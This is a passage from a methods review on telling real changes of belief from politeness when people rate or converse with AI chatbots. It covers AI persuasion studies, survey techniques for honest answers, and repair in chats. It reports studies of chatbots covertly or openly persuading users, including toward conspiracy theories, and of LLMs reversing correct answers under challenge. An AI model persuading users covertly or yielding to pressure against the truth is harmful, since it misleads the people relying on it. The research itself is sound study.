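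It is also hard to tell whether professionals have changed their minds or are just going along with an AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI coding agent to help them analyse data. For each of several judgement calls, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists took the agent's side in 86% of the decisions. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the specialists were persuaded or went along. Specialists who went along were more likely to be saving time than being polite, but in either case they might have had only the agent's reasons to give.

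Stated belief and public expression differed more in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument substantially changed their stated belief, but only the arguments against the theory had much effect on the mock social media posts they also wrote. People whose ratings had risen may not have meant them, or may have believed the theory a little more but not wanted to look foolish in a post. The second explanation assumes only an ordinary wish to avoid embarrassment, and if it is right, the posts reflected belief less accurately than the ratings did.

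### Asking again months later

Politeness towards a chatbot should fade soon after the chat. If part of a change in opinion remains weeks later, when the chatbot is gone and many participants have forgotten what the study was about, politeness is an unlikely explanation for that part.

In the best-known example, reported in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an LLM that presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was about as large two months later. Changes in political opinions have proved less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer before contacting their participants again, in September 2026.

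| Conversation | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM against a conspiracy theory | Belief down by about 20% | About the same | 2 months |
| GPT-4o on British politics | Full effect | 36% to 42% of it | 1 month |
| Various AIs on British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 10 months (median) |
| Human persuaders on British policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 10 months (median) |
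| AI compared with canvassers, donations | 14.7p more | 1.4p more, not distinguishable from zero | About 4.5 months |

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That is right about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could have been either politeness or real changes of mind, because honest opinions also fade as people forget the arguments and hear different ones. A follow-up therefore gives a lower bound on how much of the AI's original effect was more than politeness. Here it is about 15%, though it could be as low as 3% given the uncertainty around the 1.9 points. For GPT-4o, the one-month figures put it above a third. Asking again after two or three days would probably raise it further, since politeness should fade sooner than the effect of an argument.

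People may also remember their last answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a polite rating look like a lasting belief. This is plausible after three weeks and much less so after ten months.

Other follow-ups also found that some of the change persists. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations that challenged people's views left them less confident for up to 21 days, while conversations that supported their views didn't make them more confident. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a similar pattern among American voters. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and the effect was weaker but still present a month later. A chatbot on their own side had little effect. This asymmetry may not rule out politeness. A courteous person could credit a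 friendly argument as easily as a hostile one, but people who already agree have little room to move up the scale and nothing to concede.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Covert persuasion is another way to rule out politeness, because people who don't realise that someone has tried to persuade them can't feel obliged to say it worked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

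The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about 11 times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The percentage points exaggerate the gap because a yes-or-no answer changes only when someone crosses the midpoint.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that pay people to sit through an argument probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users do so. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies do not carry over to the real world. On this reading, the open conversation really did change minds, but such conversations are uncommon outside experiments.

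The same numbers could arise if covert argument is weak for other reasons. Few people talk to a chatbot about economic policy every day, and an argument slipped into an answer about something else has to be short. Any effect it had in the second week may also have faded by the eighth, when people in the open conversation had just heard their arguments.

Courtesy and demand effects may also explain some of the open conversation's effect. Its participants knew that somebody had argued with them and could guess why they were asked the next question, whereas the covert group didn't know of any argument to credit or anyone to please. The contrast alone fits this explanation as well as the others, but the size of the gap is harder to explain this way. A mild hint about what the researcher expects shifts answers by around 0.13 standard deviations, so demand would have to be about two and a half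 times as strong to account for the whole gap. And in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, making the attempt at persuasion more obvious reduced its effect. Courtesy might account for a few of the 21 points, but differences in how much argument people heard, and how recently, are a better explanation for most of them.

Researchers could test whether people have changed their minds or are agreeing out of politeness by giving two groups the same arguments in a single sitting, openly in one group and disguised as background information in the other. Both groups would give their opinions immediately afterwards and again a week later. If the open group agreed more at first, but the difference disappeared within the week while the disguised group's opinions held steady, the extra agreement was probably politeness.

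## Asking in ways that make honesty easier

Researchers who wait weeks for politeness to fade also lose some honest changes of mind. It is faster to change the question or the setting so that people have less reason to hide what they think. Survey researchers developed most methods for doing this to help people admit to things such as drug use, prejudice or tax evasion. Almost all the evidence comes from studies without an AI, so the effects may be larger or smaller when the question is about a chatbot.

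### Private answers

The simplest method is to hide the answer from anyone whose opinion matters to the judge. In Asch's group-pressure experiments of the 1950s, students said aloud which of three lines matched another, after hearing several accomplices give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about 37% of the time, but only about 12.5% of the time when they could write their answers privately. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, so roughly two thirds of the agreement was false concession.

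Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) put students in separate cubicles, where they answered by pressing a button. These students made fewer errors than those who sat face to face, but more than those who judged alone. The remaining errors may have been sincere, since Deutsch and Gerard thought people also treat others' answers as information. Similarly, a user who privately writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, because they think the chatbot probably knows better, is reporting a real belief.

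Adults may feel less of this pressure from machines. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) replaced Asch's accomplices with three small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine often repeated the robots' wrong answers, but adults did not. The robots were not LLMs, and the adults had no reason to think the robots could judge lines better than they could, so adults might still defer to a current chatbot on a question of history.

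Complete anonymity also prevents researchers from matching verdicts to transcripts, so they can learn how many judges had doubts but not which remarks caused them. Judges could instead choose a code that links their verdicts to the transcripts without identifying them, but they would have to trust that the code keeps them anonymous. Some online workers may doubt any such promise because they know the platform pays them through a personal account.

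### A separate asker

A judge who rates a chatbot inside the chat has two possible audiences, the chatbot and the researchers. Moving the question to a separate form, as in the same-computer experiment, removes the chatbot as an audience but not the researchers.

Removing the human interviewer can help, but it doesn't make everyone honest. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, describe a study by Kreuter and colleagues that asked university alumni about poor academic results and checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common when an interviewer asked by telephone, but they remained common when alumni answered a recorded voice or filled in a form on a website.

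Researchers could use one study to test whether judges are being polite to the chatbot, to the researchers, or to both. Half of the judges would rate the chatbot in the chat and half on a form. Within each group, half would be told that the researchers will see only group totals. If ratings are lower on the form, judges were being polite to the chatbot, and if they are lower when only totals are visible, judges were being polite to the researchers. About 770 judges would give each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who report doubts, since each comparison needs about 385 people on each side and every judge counts in both.

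### Paying for accurate answers

Payment makes a polite answer expensive. The judge states the probability *p* that a claim is true, and the researchers pay according to a quadratic rule:

payment if the claim is true = 1 − (1 − p)²

payment if the claim is false = 1 − p²

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a chatbot's claim is true. An honest report of 0.3 earns £0.51 if the claim is true and £0.91 if it is false, so the judge expects 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = £0.79. If the judge reports 0.7 to be polite, the two payments swap, and the expected amount is 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 0.51 = £0.63, which is 16p less.

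In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* loses (p − q)² compared with an honest report. With a top payment of £1, reporting 0.4 instead of 0.3 therefore costs only a penny. If the judge would give up 20p for the comfort of full agreement over full disagreement, and proportionally less for smaller moves, 0.4 is the best report. With a top payment of £10, it would be 0.31. Modest bonuses should stop people from pretending to be convinced, but they won't stop them from being slightly generous.

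The rule also works only if people care solely about the average payment. A report of 0.5 earns £0.75 whether or not the claim is true, so it appeals to anyone who dislikes risk. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, but people may misunderstand that too. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that participants reported probabilities less truthfully when they saw detailed information about how such payments worked. It may be better to tell judges only that honest reports earn the most.

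Researchers can pay for accuracy only if they can check the answer. They can check when a tower opened or whether a partner was human, but not whether a judge felt deceived. For answers that can't be checked, Drazen Prelec (2004) proposed the "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards answers that are more common than respondents as a whole predicted. Few people could work out why this method rewards honesty, so they have to trust the researchers that it does.

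### What payment did to partisan answers

Most evidence on paying people for accurate answers comes from American politics, where supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favorably than opponents do. They may believe what they say or may be cheering for their side. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked national samples in 2004 and 2008 about facts such as the unemployment rate, and offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were errors that favored their party and 28.1% were errors in the other direction, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the gap was 6.1 points.

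In 2008, another group received no money but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Their gap was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for people who were paid and 9.9 for people who got neither treatment. The request narrowed the gap about as much as payment did, but it hardly changed the share of correct answers (33.5% with it, 33.2% without). Errors that suited people's own party became less common, and errors that didn't became more common. If people had been hiding facts they knew, they should have started giving the right answers. They seem instead to have guessed in a less partisan way. Payment did raise the share of correct answers, by 4.2 points across both surveys, which fits hidden knowledge better but could also come from thinking harder.

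Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that paying people for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when they also paid people for answering "don't know". Some partisans had apparently been guessing in their party's favour without much belief in their answers. Users who repeat a date that a chatbot gave them may also be guessing, and a questionnaire that rewards only correct answers gives them no reason to say they don't know.

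Later work suggests a smaller effect. In Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies, summarised in PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, treatments meant to reduce partisan answering shrank party differences by about a quarter on average. Payment shrank them by about a third. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) calls the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous".

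One reason for their doubt is that payment can change a belief as well as reveal it. A user who accepted 1899 during a chat might think harder when offered a pound, remember the world's fair and write 1889. That answer is honest, but it overstates how sceptical the user was when the chat ended. Khanna and Sood (2018) tried to limit this by mentioning the payment only after people had read the question. This works only once, because people then expect payment for later questions.

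People may also answer with what they think the researchers believe. When researchers pay for correct answers, someone who accepts a conspiracy theory can easily guess which answer will earn the money. Graham avoided this problem by paying for correct economic forecasts, since nobody yet knew the answers. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, he found no evidence that people had been giving insincere answers. The problem matters less when judges say whether their partner was human, because judges and researchers agree on what would settle the question.

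Payment also reduced conformity when Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment. People gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time without payment and 25% with it. Asch got a much larger drop by letting people answer privately, although the experiments were about 70 years apart. The people who were paid still had to answer aloud, and they may have preferred losing a little money to standing out.

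### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. Suppose the question is "Did the chatbot fool you?" and each judge first rolls a die that nobody else can see. A judge who rolls a one must say yes, a judge who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the chatbot fooled that person.

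The researcher can still work out the overall rate. Two thirds of judges answer truthfully and one sixth have to say yes, so if *t* is the true rate,

share saying yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × t

If 40% say yes, then t = (0.40 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.35, so the chatbot fooled 35% of them.

The protection is only partial. If the true rate is 35%, about 73% of the people who say yes really were fooled, and a judge who works this out may not feel very safe. Because of the added randomness, the researcher in this example also needs about 2.4 times as many people to get the same precision as a direct question.

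The calculation also goes wrong if people ignore the die. If one judge in ten always says no, the share saying yes falls from 40% to 36%, and the estimate falls from 35% to 29%. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024), in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, say that the method only partly removes evasive answers and compare models that correct for this. One model needs two groups with different odds of having to answer truthfully. From the two groups' rates of "yes", researchers can then estimate both the true rate and the share of people who always say no.

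Mississippi's 2011 vote on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception provided an unusually good test of these methods. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters opposed the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned people who had voted in 19 counties, where the true "no" vote was 65.3%. When asked directly, only 30% said they had voted no, and almost 20% refused to answer or said they didn't know. After weighting, the direct question underestimated the "no" vote by an average of 23.6 points per county, while randomised response overestimated it by 4.0 points.

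That success may have been partly luck. People were asked to toss a coin twice. For practice, they were to say yes if the first toss was heads or if they had voted in the election. All of them had voted, so everyone should have said yes, but about 8% said no. When asked how the first toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. Some may never have tossed a coin. If those people answered as if it had landed on heads, the corrected estimate of the "no" vote is 54.9%, which is about ten points too low but still closer than the estimate from the direct question.

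Höglinger and Jann warn that an accurate total can hide false denials and false admissions that cancel out. They had 6,152 people play online dice games for a $2 bonus, then asked them whether they had cheated. In one game, the researchers could see who had. Randomised response with forced answers did no better than a direct question.

Höglinger and Jann also tried the crosswise model, which pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different. This led to fewer false denials but more false admissions. Careless answers can produce such errors. If a chatbot fooled nobody and one judge in ten picked "same" or "different" at random, the estimate would be that about 5% of judges were fooled.

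These results don't give AI researchers much reason to use randomised response. Most people don't find it shameful to have believed a chatbot, and an online study has no interviewer to make sure participants roll the die.

### List experiments

A list experiment also hides individual answers, but without dice. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) traces it to a 1984 work by Miller. Half of the judges might see four harmless statements about a conversation, such as "I laughed at least once", and report how many are true of them without saying which. The other half see the same statements plus "I thought my partner was a real person". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the difference suggests that 40% thought their partner was real.

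Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested this method on the Mississippi vote. Their harmless items included paying union dues and giving money to the conservative Tea Party. The average count was 1.544 without the item about voting for the amendment and 2.106 with it, which implies that 56.2% had voted yes and 43.8% no. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the "no" share was 57.0%, still below the actual "no" vote.

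The interval was also very wide, from 30.7% to 57.0%, even though 1,352 people took part. A direct question would have been as precise with less than a twentieth as many people, because answers to the harmless items vary from person to person and add noise unrelated to the vote. A list experiment would be nearly useless in a typical laboratory study of 100 judges.

A judge who answers "none" or "all" also reveals their answer to the sensitive item. Researchers therefore choose harmless items that rarely go together, such as union dues and the Tea Party on the Mississippi list. Rosenfeld and colleagues still found signs that adding the sensitive item had changed people's answers to the others or that some people had lied about it.

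Researchers need somewhat fewer participants if they also ask the question directly. They accept every admission and use the list only to estimate how many of the others are hiding something. This assumes that nobody makes a false admission, which is reasonable for drug use but less so for AI studies, where people sometimes claim a suspicion they never had.

### The bogus pipeline

Edward Jones and Harold Sigall (1971) described attaching people to an impressive machine that supposedly measured their true attitudes through tiny muscle movements. To make this convincing, the experimenter first has the machine display answers that the participant gave earlier and the researchers secretly copied. The participant then predicts what the machine will show about the attitude being studied. Lying seems pointless and embarrassing because the participant expects the machine to expose it.

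Sigall and Page (1971) found that white American students attached to such a machine described Black people less favourably than those who simply filled in ratings. Roese and Jamieson (1993) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that the method reduces socially desirable answers. But less flattering answers aren't necessarily more honest.

Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi (1978) avoided this problem because they knew what their participants were hiding. Much as in McMillen and Austin's experiment, an accomplice gave students information about a test in advance. Students were more likely to confess this when they were attached to the machine. This is the most relevant evidence for suspicion probes, since it involves concealment from a researcher. But a judge who had a vague doubt about a chatbot may not know what to confess, unlike a student who knows they received a tip.

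The method fails with anyone who doubts the machine, which is a particular problem in studies of whether people trust an AI. A researcher could now say that a program detects hidden opinions from typing patterns, and many participants would probably find this plausible. But those who saw through the chatbot might also see through the program, so the method would work worst on the people whose doubts the researcher most wants to uncover. It also deceives participants a second time, which requires another debriefing and may make them more suspicious in later studies.

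### What each method costs

The sample sizes in the table are relative to a direct question that gives an equally precise estimate.

| Method | Bias it addresses | Main weakness | Cost in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Agreeing or staying silent because others will see the answer | Judges may not believe that the answers are private | None; about 385 people per group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% |
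| Separate asker | Politeness towards the chatbot or interviewer who would otherwise ask | Judges may still want to please the researchers | None; the same as for private answers if researchers compare two askers |
| Paid accuracy | False concessions that cost nothing | Judges may reconsider or guess the answer key | None, but researchers pay bonuses |
| Randomised response | Fear that someone will learn one's own answer | Judges may ignore the instructions | 2.4 times as many people with the die, almost 4 times with the Mississippi coin toss |
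| List experiment | Fear that someone will learn one's own answer | The extra item may change how judges count the others | More than 20 times as many people in Mississippi |
| Bogus pipeline | Deliberate concealment, including false denial | Judges may not believe in the machine | None in theory, but sessions take longer and some judges will see through it |

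## Using repair and accommodation to measure belief

A researcher who distrusts people's answers can look at how they behaved in the conversation. A user who asks a chatbot "1899? Wasn't it 1889?" reveals a doubt without being asked. Users who say nothing reveal very little, so the researcher needs to create a moment when a doubtful listener would have something to say and compare it with a similar moment when they wouldn't.

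### Planting an error

Galantucci and Roberts crossed people's chats and then asked them questions to find out who had noticed. Researchers could also plant a problem in a chat and study the replies.

Suppose judges are planning a trip to Paris with a chatbot. Some days earlier, they took a general quiz that asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the researchers keep only those who knew, because the others have no reason to object to a wrong date. During the chat, software adds a sentence to one of the chatbot's replies, giving the year as 1899 to a randomly chosen half of the judges and as 1889, the correct year, to the rest. The correct version is the control, since some people query any date and others say "okay" to everything. If 25% of judges question 1899 and 5% question 1889, the error raises the rate of questioning by 20 percentage points.

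After the chat, judges fill in a form that asks how old the tower was when the First World War began in 1914. A judge who answers 15 has used the chatbot's date instead of the right one, which gives 25.

An incoherent remark, such as a sentence about penguins in the middle of advice on tickets, gives people nothing to believe, so researchers don't need to quiz them on it. Researchers can use it to test whether people object to nonsense, but not whether they believe false claims.

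Coders then read the judge's next few turns, with the dates blanked out so that they can't tell the two groups apart.

| Code | Example | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | "1899? Wasn't it 1889?" | The judge noticed a conflict | Whether the chatbot's answer settled it |
| Hedged doubt | "Oh, I thought it was older than that" | The judge probably noticed | How strong the doubt is |
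| Acceptance | "Oh, okay" | The judge was willing to go on | Whether the judge noticed or believed anything |
| Later reliance | "15 years", on the form | The judge used the wrong date | Whether the judge believed it or took the nearest date to hand |

The codes are most useful together. A judge who types "oh, okay" and later answers 25 probably made a false concession, though they may have accepted the wrong date at first and remembered the right one later.

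Coders will sometimes disagree, especially about hedged doubt. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters when repairs are rare. If two coders each label 10% of replies as repairs, they will agree on 82% of replies by chance, so observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

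Typing delays can add some evidence, but only when averaged across judges, because a single judge might pause for many reasons. If judges who read the wrong date, 1899, take two seconds longer on average to start typing than those who read the correct one, 1889, the wrong date probably caused the delay, although some judges may have spent that time looking up the answer.

Deleted text could reveal more. In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, Mills and Redeker (2023) had pairs of Dutch speakers solve mazes together using chat software that sent every keystroke to a server. When someone typed "top row", deleted it and wrote "first row", the software could show the partner both versions, joined by "umm" or "I mean". The sender saw only the message they had meant to send. In earlier experiments, similar software inserted questions such as "huh?" that seemed to come from the partner.

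In a study of AI, software that records unsent text could capture a judge typing "wasn't it 1889?", deleting it and sending "oh, okay". This is about as close as researchers can get to watching someone notice an error and let it pass, but the judge may have deleted the question after deciding that the chatbot was right. Judges would also have to consent to the recording, and those who remember consenting may type more carefully.

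Altering messages also changes the conversation. In Mills and Redeker's maze task, participants who received artificial corrections described locations more abstractly and performed worse. Planting one error per conversation is therefore safer than planting several, since the first may change how the judge responds to the next.

### Less repair when the partner is a machine

Counting repairs measures doubt only if doubtful people are equally willing to speak up whoever the partner is. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, found that they are not. The 108 participants each talked for ten minutes with Cleverbot, one of the chatbots from the echoborg studies. They spoke aloud, and a researcher in another room typed their words into the program. Some participants heard Cleverbot's replies from a woman with a hidden earpiece,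 and the others read them on a screen. The researchers told about half of each group that a chatbot was choosing the words and said nothing about chatbots to the rest.

Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, measured how often participants responded to one of Cleverbot's remarks by starting a repair, such as "What?" or "I don't understand". Corti left out apparent problems of hearing, because people reading a screen can't mishear. The transcripts were coded without knowledge of which group they came from, and a second coder's labels for 16 of them agreed well with the first set (kappa = 0.81).

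The table gives the odds of starting a repair relative to people who met the woman and knew nothing about a chatbot. The last figure was calculated from the published coefficients, assuming they all come from one statistical model.

| Source of Cleverbot's words | Participants knew about the chatbot | Relative odds of starting a repair |
|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 1 |
| A person | Yes | 0.59 |
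| A screen | No | 0.68 |
| A screen | Yes | about 0.52 |

If people in the first group had started a repair after 20% of Cleverbot's remarks, an odds ratio of 0.59 would lower the rate to about 13%.

LSE's summary of the paper, *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, states that the presence of a person "didn't make a difference". The paper's abstract reports that it did, and the results support the abstract. Reading the words on a screen lowered the odds of a repair by 32%, although the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.48 to 0.97) only just excludes no effect.

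The summary may still be partly right about the reason. In Corti and Gillespie's earlier work, most people who read a chatbot's replies on a screen suspected a computer without being warned, while few who met an echoborg did. The screen may therefore have reduced repairs by making people suspect a machine. If so, it should have mattered less to people who already knew they were talking to one. The estimates are consistent with this, with relative odds for a screen of about 0.87 among people who knew and 0.68 among those who didn't, but chance could easily explain the difference.

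Participants let some odd remarks from Cleverbot pass. One asked about a strike on the London Underground, got a reply about "a celestial being", and said "Fair enough." Another heard "I don't speak German, but my grandfather is German" in a conversation about books, said "Okay cool" and went back to the books. When someone started a repair and Cleverbot failed to clear things up, participants went along with its new remark more than half the time. When Cleverbot said it wanted to eat a cookie, one participant replied, "You can eat it if you want, but give me one as well."

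Belief can't explain why people who knew about the chatbot questioned it less, because much of what it produced was too incoherent to believe. Courtesy doesn't explain it well either. People should be at least as polite to a woman sitting opposite them as to a screen, yet they questioned her more. Courtesy could still account for this if asking someone to explain themselves is polite, as it sometimes is. Corti and Gillespie favour a simpler explanation, that people put less effort into reaching mutual understanding with a partner they think is a machine.

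The lack of effort was selective, since participants still answered about 84% of Cleverbot's own requests for clarification. Neither the screen nor the knowledge that it was a chatbot significantly changed this rate, but there were only 210 such requests, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

This makes it risky to compare an AI with a person by counting repairs. Suppose 60 of 100 judges disbelieve a planted error whoever it comes from. If 30 of them would challenge a person, then with odds of 0.59, about 22 would challenge a machine. A researcher who took silence for belief would conclude that the machine had fooled eight more people, although 60 judges disbelieved the error in both cases. The count is safer for comparing two versions of a chatbot when judges think the same thing about both.

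Cleverbot was far less fluent than current systems, and it produced nonsense rather than plausible falsehoods. People may try harder with a chatbot that usually makes sense, so the size of the effect may be different with current systems.

### Repair in conversations with language models

The chatbot also does little to help users expose misunderstandings. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT assumed, without asking, that the violin had broken. When the next message mentioned small pieces of glass, it switched to the bottle without acknowledging the change. It apologised for the misunderstanding only when the user pointed it out.

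ChatGPT's apologies weren't a reliable sign that it had found the problem. When asked whether 9791 is prime, it wrongly said no. It changed its answer to yes after "Are you sure?" and back to no after "Are you now sure?" Pütz and Esposito argue that a chatbot can take part in a repair without grasping what the repair is about, and that the understanding comes from the user. They chose a handful of examples to illustrate this argument, so their paper doesn't show how often such failures happen.

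Later models respond to challenges in very different ways. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five LLMs 5,111 maths problems, about half of them unsolvable. They followed up each answer with "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", where the suggested answer was always wrong.

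GPT-4o kept its correct answers more than 99% of the time, while a DeepSeek model kept its correct answers only 57% of the time after "Are you sure?" But GPT-4o also repeated about three quarters of its wrong answers to impossible problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 34% to 46% of its wrong answers to such problems after the first two follow-ups, but only 13% after the misleading one. All five models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

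These differences would affect a planted-error study. If two equally doubtful judges ask "Are you sure?", the one who gets an apology will look sceptical, while the one who gets "Yes, 1899" may give up and use the wrong date. Researchers comparing chatbots should therefore script the reply to the first challenge, or treat judges' behaviour after it as partly caused by the chatbot.

Large chat logs appear to contradict the idea that people make little effort with machines. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. On average, users corrected a misunderstanding or rephrased a request in 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant.

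But the number of repairs depends on how much trouble there is as well as on how willing people are to raise it. Corti and Gillespie used the same chatbot in every group, whereas the assistants and tasks in these logs differed. Users were also mostly trying to get something they had asked for. Shaikh and colleagues give "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" as an example of a repair. That user can't use the answer until the chatbot gets it right, so they have a much stronger reason to speak up than someone who has read a wrong date in passing. A planted error will probably draw more repairs if the judge needs the information.

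The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o-mini assigned them after three of the researchers had labelled a sample by hand, with an average kappa of 0.71. Much of the researchers' early disagreement was over whether a question was a request for clarification or for more information, and "Really?" is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Some users abandon a conversation instead of repairing it. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of an instruction the user had given in the previous half hour. A transcript that ends in "oh, okay" may come from someone who then opened a new chat to ask again. A planted-error study should let judges start over and use software to link their sessions.

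### What borrowed words show

Researchers can also examine accommodation. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which participants took turns naming and matching pictures with what they thought was a person or a computer, though every reply came from a script. Participants tended to reuse their partner's word for an object, and did so more when they thought the partner was a computer, particularly one that seemed less capable.

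People probably copied the computer's words to make sure it would understand them. If so, a user who picks up a chatbot's vocabulary may be showing low confidence in its abilities rather than belief in what it says. Some copying doesn't depend on beliefs. *Syntactic alignment between computers and people* (2003) reports that participants strongly tended to repeat the grammatical form of their partner's last remark, whatever they believed about the partner.

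Perspective-taking is another possible sign of what people believe about a partner. Suppose a partner across a table asks for "the folder on the right" when there is a folder on each side. The listener can choose the one on their own right or the one on the partner's. In 2011, Duran and colleagues found that more people took the partner's point of view if they thought the partner was a computer. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, found the reverse. Their participants stuck to their own point of view more with a computer than with a person, and more with a modern computer than with an outdated one. Loy and Demberg think people have come to expect computers to do the adjusting.

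Perspective-taking might therefore reveal whether judges think their partner is a machine without anyone mentioning machines. But the direction of the effect reversed within about 12 years, and it may have changed again since Loy and Demberg first submitted their paper in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

Researchers would have to calibrate the measure within each study. They could tell one group that the partner is human, tell a second that it is a machine, and tell a third nothing. If the first group takes the partner's point of view in 60% of trials, the second in 40% and the third in 45%, that is consistent with a quarter of the third group thinking the partner was human. This assumes that the first two groups believed what they were told and that everyone in the third had settled on one view. Participants who were undecided throughout could also produce 45%.

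### Testing actions instead of beliefs

Albert and colleagues would rather judge an AI by its actions in a conversation than by anyone's verdict on it. To run their Conversational Action Test, a researcher chooses a setting that conversation analysts know well, such as booking a table by phone. The researcher collects recordings of the AI and of people in that setting, transcribes both, and selects practices to compare, with a clear criterion for success in each. Finally, the researcher asks whether the AI carries out the practices competently, whether others treat it as a competent participant, and what its designers could improve.

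To meet the criterion for opening a call, the caller must return any greeting and move on to the reason for calling, which Google Duplex did. It also got through repairs, but less precisely than people do. When Duplex asked for a table on "Wednesday the seventh", a restaurant worker replied, "For seven people?" Duplex answered that it was for four, which was true but didn't address the misheard date. The worker then had to ask when the booking was for.

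The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2018 that a good test of machine intelligence should centre on repair, which Albert and colleagues quote him as calling a "quintessentially human activity". The idea is attractive because a scripted answer rarely fixes an unexpected misunderstanding. The partner has to work out which part of the conversation went wrong. But ChatGPT sometimes gave a suitable answer to a correction, as in the violin and prime number examples, when nothing suggested it had found the mistake. A test therefore needs several versions of the same misunderstanding, including some where repeating the user's words won't help.

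Albert and colleagues also object to the question behind most studies in this field, because they regard sorting conversational partners into humans and machines as a category error. In everyday talk, they argue, people rarely ask themselves whether a partner is human and instead attend to whether each reply fits the one before. On this view, the worker who took Duplex's booking treated it as a caller, and we can make sense of the call without assuming a hidden belief that the caller was human. Also on this view, a verdict given to a researcher afterwards is a new action in a different situation, not a report of a belief held during the call.

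Researchers who measure attitudes can reply that the same behaviour often comes from different states of mind. Corti, who uses conversation analysis himself, points out that people can understand one another's intentions without showing it in their behaviour. Two users may both type "oh, okay" to a chatbot, yet one later tells a friend that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and the other says 1889. This difference is hard to explain unless they already believed different things when they typed the same words.

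For factual claims, the attitude researchers have the better case. A conversation analyst could rightly answer that talking to a friend is also conduct and needs its own analysis, but a belief is useful to researchers because it helps predict what someone will do in the next situation.

The objection is stronger when the question is whether a partner is human. Most people who met an echoborg without a warning did not sense that they were dealing with a machine, and some may have had no belief about it until they were asked. A choice between "human" and "AI" forces these people to invent a belief. Researchers could reduce the problem by adding a third answer, "I never thought about it", and asking whether it applies before they mention that the partner might have been an AI.

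## A worked study that estimates belief from imperfect answers

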